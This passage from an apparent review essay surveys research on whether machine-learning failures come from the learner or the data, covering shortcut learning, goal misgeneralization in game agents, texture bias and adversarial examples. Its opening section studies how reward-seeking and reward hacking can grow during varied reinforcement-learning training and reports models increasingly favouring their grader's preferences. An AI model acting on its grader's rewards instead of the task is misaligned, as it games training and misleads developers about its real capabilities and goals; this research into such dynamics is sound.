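Some evidence comes from the training of real models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an update rule of the same form as Geodesic's to predict how behaviours will change when reinforcement learning follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The rule is

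change in θ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the average advantage of those attempts, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If the behaviour's reward is g standard deviations above that of the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − π) × g, so the change is proportional to π(1 − π)g. A behaviour that appears in half of all attempts grows about 25 times as fast as one with the same g that appears in 1%.

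If g is zero, the behaviour doesn't change. This differs from Geodesic's result because the Beam calculation compares one behaviour with everything else combined, while Geodesic scores each complete way of succeeding or failing separately. Experiments could settle whether a trait that the reward ignores stays the same or grows, by fine-tuning models to show such a trait at different rates and then training them on something else.

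The Beam developers compared the reward gains they predicted from the fine-tuned model with the gains that reinforcement learning produced across 318 training runs. They found that the fine-tuned model was a useful guide to later behaviour, but that behaviours could become much more or less common. Starting prevalence and reward advantage together gave more accurate predictions. This supports the idea that both starting tendencies and rewards matter, though only for one developer's training recipe. It doesn't test the claims about hidden motives, because the developers have to recognise a behaviour to measure its prevalence.

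*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looks inside a model instead. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to split the change in a trait's average into two parts. The selection part is the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, and the transmission part covers changes in the trait as it passes from parents to offspring. For language models, answers take the place of organisms, and reward determines success.

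The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps and tracked internal features, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool had picked out. They held each answer's feature scores fixed, which removed the transmission part of the Price equation, so any change in a feature's average had to come from selection. The equation accounted accurately for the changes, which is partly to be expected because the full equation is true by definition. A more informative result is that a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average moved. The size and course of the change varied between features, and the correlation could shift during training.

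### Varied training and reward-seeking

Each model so far has had only one kind of task. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, considers what happens when a system trains on many kinds, and whether this favours reward-seeking, in which the system chooses actions because of what it believes its grader rewards.

A model doesn't need to think about reward to earn it. In the extreme case, it could memorise a good action for every training situation. The essay therefore compares two ways of succeeding. On each task environment,

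expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on local skills, habits that suit that particular environment. Training changes all three. If s is higher than l, p rises. Each skill also improves with practice, in proportion to how often the model uses it.

When reward-seeking starts rare, local skills get nearly all the practice. On a single environment, they may catch up with reward-seeking before it spreads, and its advantage disappears. Reward-seeking can still win if it starts with a large enough lead and local skills improve slowly, or if it starts level with them but improves much faster.

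Adding environments shifts this balance toward reward-seeking if reward-seeking transfers between environments better than local skills do. Suppose a model reasons about reward once in every 1,000 attempts and makes 1,000 attempts in each environment. With one environment, reward-seeking gets one attempt's worth of practice and local skills get 999. With 100 environments and perfect transfer, reward-seeking gets 100 attempts' worth of practice, while the local skills for each environment still get 999.

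The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the required number of environments by about the same factor. If that factor were 3, and a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 required 30 environments, then 1 in 10,000 would require 90 and 1 in 100,000 would need 270. The pattern held in simulations where the environments differed and similar ones shared more, provided that reward-seeking was an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

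In this model, reward-seeking can therefore still emerge when its prior probability is low. This is awkward for developers, because varied training is also an obvious remedy for goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin in CoinRun broke the link between reward and the right-hand wall, but no such variation can break the link between reward and reward-seeking, because a model that works out what its grader rewards does well in every environment.

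The same argument applies to any pattern that is useful everywhere. One commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic generalises well and isn't reward-seeking. Trying to do what the user asked would also transfer across many environments. Wherever the grader rewarded exactly that, it would earn as much as reward-seeking, so variety alone wouldn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. The advantage would come from environments where hacking earns more reward, which is a fault in the rewards, or from the starting probabilities. A developer who wanted varied training without reward-seeking could therefore try raising the starting probability of honest effort and removing the environments where hacking earns more.

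*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related effect for language models that train on problems with checkable answers. Training can shift a model away from a specialised method and towards one that is easier to apply widely, such as brute calculation, even though the specialised method solves its own problems correctly. A strategy can therefore benefit from being general as well as from being correct, and the general strategy need not involve any thought about reward.

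*Physics of RL* lists several of its assumptions as unrealistic. It sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, adds up transfer between environments in a simple way, and assumes that practice at local skills doesn't improve reward-seeking. Relaxing the last assumption would make reward-seeking more likely to win, since an AI that thinks about its grader still needs to know how to do the task. The commenter who mentioned arithmetic also objected that the mathematical model leaves out the extra effort of thinking about reward. That effort might not be worthwhile if reward-seeking added little to a skill the AI already had.

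The essay proposes tests but reports none. Researchers could fine-tune a language model to reason about reward at a known rate, choose environments where this helps, and train on one environment at a time to measure how fast each skill improves and how well it transfers. They could then train on larger sets and check whether reward-seeking becomes dominant from a lower starting rate, as predicted. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides separate evidence that reward-seeking can increase during training. It mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences, but this doesn't show that the variety of environments caused the increase.

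In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. Van der Weij and colleagues, who also include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, use it to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the pressure responsible for a bad trait. They verified the framework on a range of training pipelines and models.

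## Experiments on artificial data where the best possible answer is known

With artificial data, researchers know the distribution the examples come from, so they can calculate how much an optimal classifier would rely on each feature. They can then attribute any reliance beyond that to the learner.

### Two features of known value

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* to separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a given learner can extract and use the feature, regardless of its predictivity.

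Each example has a label, −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the potential shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ if the label is +1 and on −μ if it is −1. A larger μ moves the two curves further apart, so the number's sign matches the label more often. The proportion of matches is called the feature's predictivity. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and 1.04 gives 0.85.

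The network doesn't receive these numbers directly. The program turns them into an input x with 100 dimensions:

x = α_s × z_s × w_s + α_c × z_c × w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and each α is an amplification factor. Amplifying the shortcut 64 times makes it much larger in the input but no more informative. The program can also make a feature less available by nesting it, which means passing it through the layers of a random network. The learner then has to undo several nonlinear steps to recover it.

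The optimal classifier for these data has a straight boundary, which a standard statistical method can find. The researchers set the correlation between the core feature and the shortcut to 0.6 within each class. When the core feature's predictivity is 0.9 and the shortcut's is 0.85, the best rule gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. This rule is right 90.7% of the time, only slightly more often than a rule that uses the core feature alone. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.78, the best rule would ignore it, because it would add no information beyond the core feature. Amplifying a feature does not change how much weight it should get.

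To find out which feature a trained model uses, the researchers test it on 900 probes that cover an even grid of values for the two hidden numbers. With the model's predictions coded as 0 or 1, and n standing for the number of probes,

reliance = (2/n) × (|Σ prediction × sign(z_s)| − |Σ prediction × sign(z_c)|)

A model that follows only the shortcut predicts 1 for the 450 probes where z_s is positive. The first sum is then 450, the second is 0 because positive and negative core values cancel out, and the reliance is 1. A model that follows only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The measure of interest is the difference from the optimal classifier:

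shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

In the example above, the optimal classifier's reliance is about −0.67. A model that followed both features equally would have a reliance of 0 and therefore a bias of about 0.67, because it would give the shortcut more weight than the optimal classifier does.

### What makes the bias larger

Hermann and colleagues trained each network on 3,200 examples, kept the core feature's predictivity at 0.9, and averaged the results over ten runs. When the shortcut was as predictive as the core feature but more amplified, the networks relied more on the shortcut. With enough amplification, they did so even when the shortcut was less predictive.

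The researchers then kept the data fixed and varied the network. With a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 amplified 64 times, deeper networks had a larger bias. In another comparison, the two features were equally predictive and the shortcut was 32 times as amplified as the other feature. Networks with nonlinear units had a larger bias than linear networks, which had relatively little, and a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. Since the data were the same within each comparison, these differences come from the learner.

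Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both features were equally amplified, networks favoured the one they could recover in fewer steps, although this result is an average of only three runs.

The same happened with simple images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature, and used each shape's colour to represent its hidden number. They placed the shapes at random and trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to predict the label. When the shapes were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. This may help explain why image classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

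By the researchers' measure, all of this bias comes from the learner, because an optimal classifier would not have it. But shrinking the circle also reduces the bias, with no change to the network, so the failure has a cause in the world too. The measure shows how much a better learner could improve on these data, but if an engineer knows which part of the input carries the shortcut, scaling that part down may be easier than changing the learner.

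### Why nonlinear networks favour the larger feature

Hermann and colleagues explain the bias with the neural tangent kernel. A very wide network trained in small steps behaves approximately like a simpler method that predicts each label from the input's similarity to the training examples. The kernel is the function that measures this similarity, and it depends on the network's architecture.

The researchers calculated how sensitive a two-layer network's predictions are to the amplification of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they generally differ:

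sign[(|ζ₁| − |ζ₂|) × (a₁ − a₂)] = sign[(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) × (a₁ − a₂)]

Here ζ is the sensitivity to a feature, a is its amplification, and μ determines how predictive it is. A positive result means that the network favours the more available feature. In effect, the network favours the feature with the larger a × μ, so if the features are equally predictive, it always favours the more available one. If μ is 1.04 for the shortcut and 1.28 for the core feature, the network favours the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's.

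The equation gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each feature varies very little within a class. With so little variation, both features would almost always indicate the right label, so the theorem doesn't exactly describe the experiments.

### Earlier experiments with easy tasks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks failed on artificial tasks that an optimal classifier would get completely right. They defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces that a boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. In one of their datasets, one feature needed a single piece and gave 95% accuracy, while each of the others needed six pieces and gave 100%.

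When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy on test data. With the simple feature left in, test accuracy was about 95%. Scrambling that feature then reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. The complex features were more predictive, so the learner accounts for the entire error. Accuracy on the training examples was 98% or more, so the networks had probably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature misclassified. That would have left little training error to push them towards the complex features.

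A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not solve the problem. On related datasets, neither combining several independently trained networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made networks use the complex features.

Simplicity can't explain every case. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where the intended feature always predicts the label and a straight boundary is enough to use it, while the spurious feature predicts the label only some of the time. In one example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels. The animal's shape always identifies it, but most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The best rule ignores the background, yet trained classifiers often use it. Nagarajan and colleagues found two reasons for this, which they call geometric skew and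 statistical skew.

Geometric skew arises because many classifiers favour small weights. In real image data, separating more examples by a fixed margin takes larger weights. A classifier can save on weights by using the background for the majority of pictures and shape only for the few animals in unusual places. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate this minority by shape, divided by the size needed to separate every picture by shape. In a linear classifier that uses the smallest possible weights, the weight w on the background satisfies

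1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

The background weight is at least 0.6 when r is 0.04 and at most about 0.05 when r is 0.95. Balancing the data brings r closer to 1.

Statistical skew arises because training stops. At first every example has about the same influence, so the first updates raise the background's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of pictures with the usual background. Later updates reduce the ratio of this weight to the weight on shape, but the ratio falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 steps would only halve it.

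To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues started with a balanced dataset and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority by ten to one. Copies don't change which boundary has the smallest weights, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature.

The effect of each skew depends on the learner as well as the data. A learner that didn't favour small weights wouldn't use the background to keep its weights small, and with unlimited training the effect of the duplicates would eventually disappear. But changing the data is enough to prevent the failure in these tasks. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers don't rely on the spurious feature here when neither skew is present. They warn that harder tasks and deeper networks can fail in other ways.

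### Steering a network with its activation function

Shah and colleagues also made collages that joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Either half was enough, or almost enough, to identify the class, but the networks used only the digit. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a harder version with ten classes to test whether a different activation function could change this.

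The researchers designed the activation functions by meta-learning. Each function was a jagged line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the points to improve the network's accuracy on separate validation data. In one version of the validation data only the digit indicated the class, and in the other only the photograph did. Each version produced its own activation function, and the researchers then trained new networks with these functions on the original, ambiguous collages.

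A network with ordinary ReLU units relied on the digits, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One of the two new functions shifted networks towards the digits, and the other shifted them towards the photographs. All the networks were trained on the same collages, so the difference comes from the learner.

Comparison with an optimal classifier doesn't help in judging this result, because both halves of a training collage are equally predictive, and a classifier can use either or both and still be optimal for the training distribution. The validation data supplied the missing information about which half the researchers wanted. That information reached the final network through its activation function instead of its training examples, much as pretraining data influence a fine-tuned model through its starting weights. Someone still had to make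 collages in which only one half was informative, and an engineer who had those collages could add them to the training set.

The control was also incomplete. Even with the function designed for photographs, networks did worse on photographs than networks trained on data where only the photograph was informative. With enough training, the networks using that function went back to relying mainly on the digits, so the result depended on stopping early. The difference was less clear when photographs of house numbers replaced the CIFAR images.

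### Availability depends on the learner and the data

In Hermann and colleagues' program, the experimenter sets amplification as a number, separately from predictivity. Availability is harder to define in general. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, notes that researchers have defined "simple" features in many ways, including by the shape of the boundary, the number of parameters required and the length of a description.

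Paren trained networks on parity tasks, where the label depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping some labels at random lowers the feature's predictivity, and using more bits lowers its availability. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled flipped labels better but did poorly on long bit strings. Plain feed-forward networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily on long strings with more data. The same feature can therefore be fairly available to one learner and almost unavailable to another. Architecture may not be the only reason for the difference, since the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings.

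A more serious complication is that availability can depend on predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) measures availability from the network's kernel. A network learns some patterns across the training examples faster than others, and a feature is more available if it aligns with the patterns the network learns quickly. When the researchers made a shortcut match the right answer more often, its availability also rose.

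This makes it harder to attribute a failure to one property or the other. If an engineer photographs more cows on sand, the background becomes less predictive and, by this measure, harder to learn, so either effect could explain an improvement. The engineer benefits because one change to the data has both effects.

The effect of a common shortcut can also last after training has finished. For a linear network that minimises squared error on clustered data, with the cluster centres at right angles to each other, Lim and colleagues show that the weight on a cluster's direction has size

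πm / (V + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is its centre's distance from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster holds 45% of the examples and another 5%, and m is 1 for both. With V at 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the common cluster has about five times the influence. With V at 0.001, both weights are close to 1.

Lim and colleagues criticise Hermann and colleagues' theory for assuming very little variation within classes, since real data vary much more. With realistic variation, linear networks also favour common shortcuts. But the two results partly concern different quantities. Among linear models, the weights in this formula give the lowest squared error on these data. The network therefore relies on the shortcut no more than the best linear model does, and the cause lies in the data.

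Availability also depends on pretraining. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs in a dataset where 95% of the cats but only 5% of the dogs were dark. With random starting weights, the colour-based shortcut was more available than the right answer. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, the right answer was more available, and the network relied on it more.

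Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measure shortcut bias without using an optimal classifier. They take pairs of examples that share one feature and differ in another, such as two digits of the same colour from different classes, and check whether the model puts such pairs in the same class more often than the true labels do. On coloured digits, training with smaller batches reduced the bias, which suggests that some of it came from the learner. Adding random noise to the images increased the bias, but the noise may have hidden a digit's shape more than its colour. In that case, an optimal classifier would also have relied more on colour, yet this measure would still count the change as bias.

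### What is lost with natural data

Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the bird fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the birds larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey made the networks rely more on the bird.

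The optimal classifier in this comparison accounts only for how predictive the bird and the background are. In a real photograph, a bird can be small, blurred or half hidden, and nobody knows how well the best possible classifier could identify it from the pixels. Some of the apparent bias might therefore be a reasonable response to birds that are hard to see. A second test used photographs of celebrities, with "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the other. That task probably has no right answer beyond the opinions of the people who labelled the pictures.

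Natural data also come without a list of features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier studies used partly artificial images, such as coloured digits, because "feature" has no general definition. For their tests on photographs, Lim and colleagues had to identify the shortcut from trained networks' predictions. They then found that this shortcut was more available than the right answer, but that result is less surprising because they had chosen the shortcut from what networks already predicted.

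Researchers can test whether a dataset contains a shortcut even without an optimal classifier. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of fake news with simple probes, such as a classifier that sees only an article's metadata. If such a probe succeeds, the paper recommends scrutinising the benchmark before the model. But the metadata probe's success shows only that the metadata can predict the label. A classifier that sees both the article and its metadata might use either one to get the same score.

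## Retraining small models with one factor changed

With photographs or video games, researchers usually can't calculate what the best possible learner would do. They can, however, train a small model many times and change one thing between runs. Either they keep the data and change the learner (its random seed, architecture or optimiser), or they keep the learner and change the data. What they can conclude depends on what they changed and whether the failure went away:

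| What changes | The failure goes away | The failure stays |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The training data left the choice open | The data settled the choice, or the learner has a strong bias |
| Architecture or optimiser | It has a learner-side cause | The data favour the failure, or the learners share a bias |
| Training data | It has a world-side cause | The new data kept the misleading link, or were too few to overcome the learner's bias |

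When every learner fails in the same way, the cause may be the data, a bias the learners share, or both. The data was the cause in the case of the surgical ink, which any sufficiently accurate classifier would have used. But the learners in such a comparison are often similar. Five image networks trained with the same optimiser, for example, may share a bias that a different kind of learner would lack. Changing the data can then show that the failure has a cause in the world, but it can't rule out a shared bias as well.

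The number of runs matters too. If ten runs out of ten fail, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as low as 74%, whereas a hundred failures out of a hundred would put it above about 97%. If two architectures are compared using one run of each, any difference may come from the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of papers on classifying medical images had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming that one model beat another. That estimate left out variation between seeds, and accounting for it raises the amount of evidence needed.

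### Changing only the seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

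The seed explains only a small part of this failure, though. Pixelation lowered the networks' scores by 56 points on average, and a run two standard deviations above the average would recover only about 5 of those points. The rest of the drop is common to all 50 networks. It could come from the lack of pixelated training images or from a bias the networks share, and training with more seeds wouldn't show which.

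D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting weights for fine-tuning. They compared how well confidence matched accuracy in two of these networks. The match was nearly identical for both on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different on a fifth type. The training photographs did not determine how a network would handle a new type of camera, so a clinic using the fifth type would need to test the particular network it planned to use.

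### An apparent preference for colour

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, but when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to investigate this and found that the obvious explanation, that the learner favours colour over shape, was at best incomplete.

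Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed a flaw in the original test. The program shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent received it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. An agent may therefore sometimes have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line. They built simpler 5 × 5 mazes in which both shapes were visible, and redrew the objects in pure colours. The simpler mazes also cut the training time for one agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor (GPU).

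They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, each with a different seed, and tested them all on the same 1,000 new mazes. To check that the agents were still competent, they measured how long each took to reach an object. A trained agent needed about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random one. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

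Given a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the agents preferred the line. If the agents had simply valued colour above shape, they would have chosen the yellow gem both times.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by how the agents receive colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and do equally well in training. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a yellow gem more easily than a red line, so it appears to prefer colour. If the line is green instead, the same agent can detect both objects and tends to choose the line, so it appears to prefer shape. An agent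 that relies on the red channel chooses the yellow gem over the green line.

If agents picked a channel at random, many should also have preferred the red line to the gem, but few did. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the mazes' background textures, whose colours were unevenly spread across the three channels, were the cause. They trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. How much an agent favoured green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line.

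The agents' preference therefore probably depended partly on the backgrounds, which were irrelevant to the task. An engineer who thought the preference was a fixed property of the learner might have looked for an architecture less sensitive to colour, even though changing the backgrounds would have shifted the agents' choices.

The experiment doesn't isolate the learner completely, because each seed determined the training mazes as well as the starting weights. Using separate seeds for the two would show how much each contributed. The channel explanation also doesn't account for some results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line is visible only in the red channel, and they expected no misgeneralization. When they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each.

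Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, developers would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also kept the learner fixed and changed the data. They trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. They counted failures where the agent died or got stuck separately from failures where it reached the end of the level without the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the second kind of failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

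In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. The training levels therefore only had to break the link between the coin and the end wall, without covering every position in the test.

In another game, the same kind of learner needed a larger change in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents did better as the region grew. But the agents still relied partly on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training.

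The learner's bias matters more in the maze than in CoinRun by Richard Ngo's measure, because preventing the failure took a larger change to the training. The comparison is rough, because the moved coins could be anywhere in a level while the cheese always stayed near its corner. Langosco and colleagues used the same training algorithm and type of network throughout, so their results can't show how much a different learner would have helped.

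### Texture against shape

The best-known case where researchers changed both sides began with experiments in 2018 and 2019. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

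Every network Geirhos and colleagues tested went by texture more often than shape. They then repainted the ImageNet training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for identifying the object. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so convolution alone does not explain the preference for texture, which has a cause in the training data.

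They also showed how useful texture is in the original photographs. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures. A network of this kind scored 10% on the repainted pictures.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared the effects of data and learner more systematically. They used more natural changes to the training images: altered colours, blur, noise, and crops that kept more of each picture. Their results for the share of decisions by shape included:

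| Change | Decisions by shape |
|---|---|
| Attention layers instead of convolution | from 23.2% to 20.2% |
| Training to recognise how a picture has been rotated | from 21.9% to 32.3% |
| The most shape-based of four architectures instead of the least | from 11.2% to 28.2% |
| Altered colours, blur, noise and larger crops | from 19.5% to 55.2% |
| The same altered images, with three times as much training | from 55.2% to 62.2% |

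The starting figures differ because the training set-ups differed. Changing the images had about twice the effect of going from the least to the most shape-based architecture, and about twelve times the effect of replacing convolution. None of the architectures reached 50% with standard training.

Hermann and colleagues also checked whether the networks found shape harder to learn. They used pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Naming the large letter and naming the small one are equally solvable tasks, and the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from the networks' inductive bias.

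That conclusion is a little too strong. The experiments show that changing the images is enough to reverse the preference, and that none of the learners tried had a strong preference for shape. A learner with such a preference might still have relied on shape on the standard images. The most shape-based network was also less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 71.1% compared with 76.6% for the standard network.

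Altering images during training is also hard to classify as a change to the data or to the learner. It counts as a world-side change under the definitions used here because the network trains on different images, but an engineer makes the change in the training code and needs no new photographs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the test itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the mixed pictures spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and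 shuffled the pieces. They conclude that the network relies mostly on local shape, such as the parts of an object.

With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy after the shuffling, compared with 76% for people. The recipe changed several things at once, including the image alterations and the length of training, so its effect can't be attributed to any one of them. Some alterations in modern recipes also resemble the shuffling test. Architecture still seems to matter, because MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet kept only 22% and 24% despite modern training.

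Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 in the same way on other kinds of images. It tended to rely more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images. Because the learner was the same, these differences come from the data.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the usual score can mislead. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%, so a rising score might mean only that a network has become worse at textures. In Hermann and colleagues' experiment, however, the share of pictures the network identified by shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, while the share it identified by texture fell from 48.4% to 23.3%. The effect of the data therefore holds despite this objection, although its exact size depends on the test.

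Later studies, including *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), gave the mixed pictures to larger models that combine vision and language. These models rely on shape more than the vision networks inside them do, according to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), and the wording of a prompt can shift the preference. So an engineer may be able to change which feature such a model uses without retraining it. But these studies tested finished models, so they don't separate the effects of training data and architecture.

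### Adversarial examples

A similar dispute began in 2019 over adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers saw these examples as bugs in the network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the examples exploit real patterns in the data, which they called non-robust features. These patterns help to predict the right answer, but people can't see them and a tiny change to the picture can reverse them.

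One of their experiments went as follows:

1. Train a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Alter each training photograph very slightly so that the classifier puts it in a particular wrong class. It might take every dog for a frog, for example.
3. Label each altered photograph with that wrong class. To a person, every label now looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

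The new network was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It couldn't have learned this from what people see in the pictures, because every picture that looked like a dog was labeled "frog". The tiny alterations must have carried information that also applies to ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also changed the data while keeping the training method. They used a network that had learned to resist attacks to remake the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with some resistance, so one cause of the vulnerability is in the world. How much this change helps depends on the strength of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and accuracy under one attack was only 2.0%, compared with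 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.

In response, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that the alterations can also carry faint traces of features that aren't fragile. These traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a version of the experiment with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this doesn't affect the dog-and-frog version, where the visible features all point to the wrong class.

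In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but almost never another. Only 0.8% of them fooled a newly trained copy in the intended way, compared with 52.1% of the usual kind. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. These examples therefore seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

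Nakkiran also created a dataset without any fragile features. Each picture was all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% had the wrong label. A simple classifier could tell them apart even after an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on nearly all test pictures after a change of just 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, and the problem also depended on the wrong labels. As in the earlier table of invented failure rates, changing either the data or the learner would remove most of the failure, so it can't be attributed entirely to either one.

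Engstrom and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also be bugs, and said they never meant that the dataset was the only cause. Perhaps only some architectures can learn the non-robust features in a dataset.

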